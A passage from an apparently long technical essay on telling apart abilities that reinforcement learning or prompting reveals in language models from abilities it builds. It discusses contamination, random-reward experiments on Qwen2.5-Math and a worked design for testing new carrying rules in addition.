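For an elicitation study, the leak test has to match the transfer task, because a leak about Roosevelt does not make talkie any better at Python. One could measure how well talkie predicts Python code before giving it any examples, much as Zeng and colleagues checked that their filtered model assigned sums a much lower probability than the unfiltered one did. Leaked programming material would most likely come from a late volume of a long-running scientific journal, and a test about historical events is unlikely to reveal it.

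### Generating all of the training data

In synthetic pretraining, a program writes all the training data, so the experimenter doesn't have to search for leaks. Zhang and colleagues generated their word puzzles from graphs that show how each quantity depends on others, so they knew exactly how many steps each puzzle took. They removed duplicates across the training and test sets. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

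In the main experiment, the models were pretrained on 10 billion tokens of puzzles with 2 to 10 steps. Given 128 attempts at each puzzle, they could then solve some with 11 to 14 steps but almost none with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on the 11-to-14-step puzzles improved pass@128 on both ranges, by up to 42 percentage points. The same training on puzzles of 7 to 10 steps or 17 to 20 steps led to little further learning, because they were too easy or too hard. This result matters for the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds, because the 15-to-20-step puzzles were known to be absent from the pretraining data. They were new only in length, though, since each step was a familiar operation.

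Two further experiments in the paper's appendix show that the result of the exposure experiment is more complicated than the 1% threshold often used to summarize it. In that experiment, the models had been exposed to a second setting only in two-step puzzles. The percentages for pretraining and reinforcement learning below are the shares of puzzles from the second setting.

| Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Transfer to the second setting |
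|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No |
| 0.1%, two steps only | 50% | No |
| 1%, two steps only | 50% | Yes, up to 20 steps |
| 1%, two steps only | 0–1% | Very little |
| 1%, two steps only | 10% | Yes, with pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 steps | None | Yes |

An exposure of 0.1% was enough when it included long puzzles, but not when it consisted only of two-step ones. Even an exposure of 1% had little effect unless the reinforcement learning also included some puzzles from the second setting. The researchers tested no exposures between 0.1% and 1% in the original experiment, so the threshold for two-step puzzles could be anywhere in that range.

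If the shares are by token, even 0.1% is about 10 million tokens, enough for tens of thousands of short puzzles. A model can evidently train on that many puzzles in a setting and still fail to benefit from later practice, just like a model trained on none.

### Held out as a matter of degree

These results suggest that "held out from pretraining" is a matter of degree. The definition requires complete absence, but the second setting was nearly as new to the model in the second row of the table as if it had been absent. The model in the last row had the same share of exposure but could transfer. A useful description therefore has to give both the amount and the kind of exposure, such as "at most 0.1% of the training data, and only two-step puzzles".

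Complete absence still has an advantage, because nobody has to decide how much exposure is harmless. If a task is merely rare, the experimenter needs a threshold, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that the threshold depends on the content of the examples and on the assistance. The ceiling of 0.03% from the 10,000-document search is below 0.1%, but the 0.1% figure comes from tiny models trained only on puzzles, so it doesn't justify treating base-8 arithmetic as effectively absent from that corpus.

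The best evidence would come from training several copies of a model with different amounts of exposure to the task and giving them all the same assistance. If the results barely change between no exposure and the most that a search of the training data could have missed, the experimenter can treat the task as held out for that purpose.

Even when researchers control all the training data, they still have to decide at what level a task counts as held out. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences that each come from a new artificial language, generated by a small random program. To predict the next token well, the model has to infer the language from the tokens so far. The ideal predictor would average the predictions of every possible language, weighting each language by how well it explains those tokens. A new language from the same generator would be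 absent from the training data, but the model would already have practised inferring new languages throughout training.

### Small and unusual models

A common objection to this work is that we can't learn much about the largest models from ones this small or strange. Zeng and colleagues' main model has 124 million parameters and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Larger old-text models were better at Python than smaller ones, so a model larger than talkie might write programs that talkie can't. A small model's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a large one would do with the same data.

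The thresholds are unlikely to carry over either. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.1% would be nearly 6 billion tokens, far more than people are likely to have written about base-8 addition. If every model needed at least 0.1%, none could learn such rare topics from the web. Larger models probably need much less exposure, which makes it harder to call a task held out, because traces too small to affect a small model could be enough for a large one.

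Historical models also have trouble with tests written in modern English. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite everyday HellaSwag questions in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Some of TypewriterLM's errors on the original questions evidently came from their modern style.

The format of a test can matter even more. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions with answers from texts of 1831 to 1930. For questions that asked for a missing phrase or sentence, the researchers checked whether a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The base version of talkie did so 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. When models had to write the missing text themselves, the instruction-tuned talkie scored only 6.3%, while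 recent GPT models scored above 90%. Underwood and colleagues suspect that talkie's post-training did not prepare it for such complicated requests. In an elicitation study that used only written answers, researchers could easily mistake this weakness for missing knowledge.

Larger historical models would help. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but *Chronologic*, from September, still tested the 13-billion-parameter version. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That is far less than Olmo 3's pretraining data, and the amount of text written before 1931 is fixed.

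The objection is much weaker when the aim is to check a method. Suppose a research group has a procedure meant to determine whether fine-tuning revealed an existing ability or created a new one. The group can fine-tune talkie on Python and apply the procedure. If the procedure indicates that talkie could already program, then either programming text leaked into its corpus or the procedure is wrong. The group should find out which before using the procedure on a model whose training data is secret.

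## When a transfer result shows that an ability was revealed or built

Any procedure for telling a revealed ability from a new one has to get from a model's scores to a claim about what it could do beforehand. In elicitation studies, the argument usually runs like this:

1. The model failed the transfer task before the assistance.
2. The transfer task was held out from the assistance.
3. The transfer task was held out from pretraining.
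4. The model succeeds at the transfer task after the assistance.
5. Therefore, the assistance built a general ability.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because each premise is weaker than the argument needs.

The low score in Premise 1 doesn't establish that the model lacked the ability, which the argument requires. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 that both scored 3.5% on generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. The second checkpoint was much readier to learn, but its initial score didn't show this.

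Premise 2 is the easiest to check, but experimenters can violate it without noticing. If they use scores on the transfer task to choose a prompt or decide when to stop training, they have made that task part of the assistance.

Experimenters need Premise 3 because they can't directly observe what a model could do before the assistance. If they could, its training data wouldn't matter. Instead, they argue that the model could not have learned something that was never in its training data. This argument requires the method, not just the item, to be new, or so rare that the model learned nothing usable from it, as with the 0.1% of two-step puzzles in the experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue.

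Premise 4 states that the model succeeded, but not why. The assistance may only have taught the model to put its answer where the grading program looks for it. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the improvement that reinforcement learning produces on unpractised subjects comes from answer format. It describes a grader that searches the text for a letter when its first attempt to extract a multiple-choice answer fails, so a score can depend on the grader as well as the model. Whatever its cause, a single success doesn't show that an ability is general.

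The weaker claim, that the assistance revealed a latent ability, needs different support:

| | To show that the assistance built a general ability | To show that it revealed a latent ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure before** | Needed across many prompts and attempts | Needed only under ordinary conditions |
| **Held out from the assistance** | The task must be absent, but the assistance may teach the method | The method must be absent too, or the assistance must be too slight to teach it |
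| **Held out from pretraining** | Needed, for the method as well as the item | Not needed, and earlier exposure makes the claim more plausible |
| **Success after** | Needed on several tasks at different distances | One task is enough |

Showing that an ability was latent requires positive evidence, not just a failure to show that it is new. This evidence could be a few correct solutions among many attempts made before the assistance, or success after assistance that carried no information about the solution.

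### When recall is the ability

One might object to premise 3 that recall is itself an ability. A student who answers a history question from memory knows the answer, even if she read it in a book. Similarly, a model that can recite a working solution can give it to anyone who wants it.

This is right about the problem in question, and for some tests that is all that matters. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can give instructions for making a poison shouldn't ignore the instructions it has memorised. But MATH-500 is a sample of 500 competition problems, and people read the score as an estimate of how well a model would do on similar problems. Memorised items make that estimate unreliable. Recall can therefore support the claim that assistance revealed an ability to reproduce the solutions to those problems, but not an ability to solve competition mathematics. It doesn't support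 the claim that the assistance built any ability.

### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

The distinction matters in a dispute about Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it by reinforcement learning on a separate set of mathematics problems, but in some runs they replaced the usual reward with a weak or worthless one. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

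| An answer earned a reward if | Change on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It was correct | +29.1 |
| It matched the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| It matched a wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | +24.1 |
| A virtual coin came up heads | +21.4 |
| It had something in the box for final answers | +13.8 |

Random rewards give a model no information about which answers are correct, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, random rewards had little effect or lowered performance.

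The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where rᵢ is its reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With random rewards, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero, so the gain must come from somewhere else.

Shao and colleagues attributed it to clipping, a safeguard that ignores further changes to a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion, typically 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with two tokens. The first has a probability of 50%. If rewards happen to raise it above 60%, the method ignores rewards that would raise it further but still applies those that lower it, so it drifts back. Below 40%, the opposite happens. The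 second token, at 85%, has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach. Only the lower limit has any effect, so clipping tends to raise the token's probability and strengthen habits that are already strong.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code in the middle of a solution, although the model had no way to run it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35% for the rest, but only 28% fits the overall score.) After training with random rewards, about 95% of its answers contained code.

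Shao and colleagues also produced the habit directly, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised the score by 15 points without any training, which is about 70% of the gain from random rewards. That is good evidence that much of the gain came from an ability the model already had. The same sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

### Whether contamination explains the gain

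Wu and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling answers, so they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these truncated problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one example, a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

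Llama's 3.8% is a useful baseline because some endings are easy to guess. Neither model completed any problems from the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models. But age alone doesn't make a benchmark easy to complete. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272 problems in Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

This is strong evidence that the model's training data contained MATH-500, but it doesn't show that recall caused the gain from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, which generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the model on 700 expressions of one length, either 5 or 10 steps, and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and overtook its own best of 16 attempts before this training. Random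 rewards gave small, unstable gains at 5 steps that faded at 10. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They concluded that contamination, not mathematical strength, explained the gain on MATH-500.

But the two test sets differ in kind as well as in contamination. A MATH-500 problem requires the solver to choose a method, and the answer is usually short. A RandomCalculation problem requires only careful arithmetic, with answers such as 6490.42220471333. Writing code that nobody runs probably helps much less with the second kind. Exact answers were so rare that the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. Leaving out a small constant, it is

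r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the right one. For the example above, an answer of 6490 earns about 0.79 and an answer of 6500 about 0.50. The runs with correct rewards therefore had richer feedback than on MATH-500, and the results are average rewards rather than shares of problems solved.

In Wu and colleagues' account of clipping, random rewards strengthen outputs to which the model already assigns a high probability. A correct answer can have a high probability because the model memorised it, but also because the problem is easy.

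New problems of the same kind as the old ones would make a fairer comparison, and the AIME contests come close to providing them. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 contest. On the 2025 contest, held after the model's training cutoff, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is consistent with contamination, but with 30 problems a year, the difference between the two years amounts to only two or three problems. Minerva Math would be a better test, because it is conventional mathematics that the model seems not to have memorised.

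### Later replies

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping switched off. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already mostly right. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is c(G − c)/G. In a group of 16, this is 4 when 8 answers are correct and about 0.9 when either 15 or only 1 is correct, so the formula alone doesn't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. They add that a strong model loses less of its signal through rewards for wrong answers. This distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't explain why random rewards would improve a model.

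Their main counterexample to the contamination explanation is a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before the training became unstable. But they also report that the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The result shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs without contamination.

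Mao and colleagues have better evidence, because they used newly generated grade-school problems. At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 scored 2.5%. Correct rewards raised that score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by only 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, it scored 13.5%, and random rewards raised that by an average of 26.8 points. The effect of random rewards was erratic across twelve mid-training checkpoints. The average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

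Generated problems rule out copies of the test items in the training data, but not practice on the same kind of problem, and OLMo 2's mid-training included task-focused data. Because the rewards were coin flips, they can't have taught the model arithmetic. Even choosing the best of 32 runs by score adds at most five bits of information about the right answers (2⁵ = 32). Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction was evidently enough to bring out behaviour that the model already had.

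*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations for the gain and calls the question open. None of the three would support the claim that random rewards built a mathematical ability in Qwen2.5. Premise 3 fails for at least half of MATH-500. Premise 1 is doubtful too, because Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the chat template, the markers that lay text out as a conversation. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from correcting for a bad format. Shao and colleagues write in their revised abstract that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

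### What reinforcement learning adds

Correct rewards carry information, so they might build an ability that random rewards can't. The main evidence against this is Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. They also found that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the solutions the trained models wrote, and that the share of problems solvable in 256 attempts fell as training went on. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

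Some of this evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, where a base model given enough attempts might recall a solution. But the base model's 9% lead at k = 128 was on Minerva Math. The smaller Qwen2.5 models that Wu and colleagues tested could complete hardly any of those problems, so verbatim recall is unlikely to explain that lead.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. In their experiment, models learned to combine f and g, and Qu reports that the models could then apply the skill in new settings.

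Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested a more natural combination. They invented thousands of biographies, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recall some of the facts, and supplied others in the prompt. Composite questions required both kinds of fact. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The model might get the editor's name from the prompt and recall the rest. Some test questions followed chains of relations that had appeared in training, others combined familiar relations into new chains, and the hardest included a relation that no training question had used.

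| Supervised training | Familiar chains | New chains | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Composite questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Reinforcement learning on composite questions then nearly doubled the scores in the first row, but added almost nothing for models that had started with composite questions. The trained version of the model with separate skills was still clearly ahead of its base version at 512 attempts per question, while the base version of the model that started with composite questions had caught up by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds new skills if the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies what it can do.

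The invented names kept the facts out of pretraining, but web text has many questions that require following a chain of relations. The model with separate skills also answered a quarter to a third of the composite questions before reinforcement learning, so it could already combine the two sources sometimes. The lead at 512 attempts is good evidence that reinforcement learning extended that ability to more questions, but not that it created the ability.

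Qu tries to explain the disagreement with two measurements that can be taken before training. Full-solution support is how readily a model produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@K at the largest practical K. Primitive coverage is the model's lowest success rate on any single step when the experimenter names the operation and supplies the intermediate result. It uses the lowest rate because one unreliable step can make the whole solution wrong.

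| | Low full-solution support | High full-solution support |
|---|---|---|
| **High primitive coverage** | The model has the parts but can't combine them, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment | Training makes existing solutions more frequent, as Yue and colleagues found |
| **Low primitive coverage** | The model lacks some of the parts | The measurements conflict: it may have memorised the answer or used other steps |

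Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G turns 48210 into 82104 and then 12104. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 new combinations in 64 attempts each. After all three received the same reinforcement learning, two still solved none, while the third, Google's Gemma 3 1B, averaged 48%.

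### Why many failures do not prove absence

Before training, Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, and its failures looked just like those of the other two models. Qu later found in the logs that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded 6 times in 128,000 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, the expected number of successes in 9,600 attempts would be 0.45, and the chance of seeing none would be about 64% (e^−0.45).

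Training also draws far more samples than most tests do. With 128 problems per step and 16 answers to each, 300 steps produce more than 600,000 answers. A solution with a 1 in 100,000 chance would turn up about six times, and training would reinforce it each time. An experimenter who had seen no success in 1,000 attempts before training might well call the result a new ability. The same caution applies to DELTA, where the model went from no successes in 128 attempts per puzzle to nearly 100%.

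More samples don't make up for a poor prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by Shao's group, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% (probably percentage points) over the default prompt. The group's paper describes such a prompt as placeholder text from a typesetting program. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, so if anything they underestimated what those models could solve.

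A failed search therefore supports only a limited statement, such as "no success in 1,000 attempts under each of these ten prompts". Such a statement fits Li and Liu's definition of accessible support, which includes a budget, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the ability.

### A worked design

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether reinforcement learning can teach an open model to add numbers whose columns carry at different values. In the version used for training, the units column carries at six and the next column at nine. To add 74 and 35, the solver adds 4 and 5 to get 9, writes 3 and carries 1. Then 7 + 3 + 1 is 11, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1, which gives 123. The training set has 500 two-column sums, and every prompt states the rule.

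The notation is new, but it uses an old method of carrying. British shopkeepers once carried at 12 pence and 20 shillings, and people still carry at 60 when they add minutes and seconds. The experimenter therefore can't claim that the method was held out from pretraining, and has to measure beforehand how well the model can use it.

| Transfer task | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New sums | 82 + 43 | Only the numbers |
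| Longer sums | Four columns | The number of steps |
| Story | 7 boxes and 4 eggs plus 3 boxes and 5 eggs, with six eggs to a box and nine boxes to a crate | The wording |
| New carrying values | Columns that carry at seven and five | The rule |
| Subtraction | 123 − 35 | The operation |
| Unrelated rules | The rewriting game with stars and dots | Everything except the need to follow instructions |

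Before any training, the experimenter tests the model on all six tasks with several prompts, some with worked examples, and then samples 1,000 attempts per problem with the best prompt. They also test single steps, such as 4 + 5 in a column that carries at six. Qu suggests also supplying the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often the model finishes it. If the model does well on single steps and finishes solutions started for it, but never completes one alone, it probably can perform the steps but can't combine them.

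The experimenter should choose the prompts, the sampling settings and the length of training on separate development problems, and save the test problems for the final comparison. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, and the experimenter tries them all on 50 test problems. If the results vary independently, the highest score will average about 63% by chance alone.

Three copies of the model then receive training of equal length:

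- The first practises the new sums with correct rewards.
- The second practises the same sums with random rewards.
- The third practises ordinary decimal sums, in the same layout, with correct rewards.

A fourth copy receives no training. Before the test, every copy gets the same few examples of the answer format, much as Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt fine-tune all models before comparing them. Each kind of training needs several runs because results can vary widely between runs. Mao and colleagues started eight random-reward runs from one checkpoint, and four ended at 59% or more while the other four ended far lower.

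To estimate how much practice with the new rule contributed, the experimenter subtracts the third copy's gain from the first copy's. If the first copy rises from 5% to 70% on new carrying values and the third from 5% to 30%, practice with the rule added 40 percentage points and general practice at addition added the other 25.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The untrained model already produces some complete solutions, and training makes them frequent | The training made an existing ability reliable |
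| Random rewards help about as much as correct ones | The training revealed an ability or improved the format |
| Decimal sums help about as much as the new sums | The model needed practice at careful addition, not at the new rule |
| Single steps work beforehand, but complete solutions appear only with correct rewards on the new sums, and the gain extends to new carrying values | The training built a combination from existing parts |
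| A single step fails beforehand under every prompt and works only after practice with the new rule | The training probably built the step itself |
| The gain is limited to columns that carry at six and nine | Whatever the model gained is narrow |
| The rewriting game improves as much as the sums | The model got better at following instructions in general |
| Nothing improves | The training failed, which doesn't show that the ability is absent |

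Some of Qu's models used G correctly inside complete solutions but failed almost every time when the prompt asked for G alone, so the experimenter should also test the single step in the middle of a partly finished sum. If the model fails there too, the case for a new ability is much stronger. Repeating the study on a model whose training data had no mixed units, such as feet and inches or hours and minutes, would strengthen the case further, though filtering all of those out of a web corpus would be very hard.
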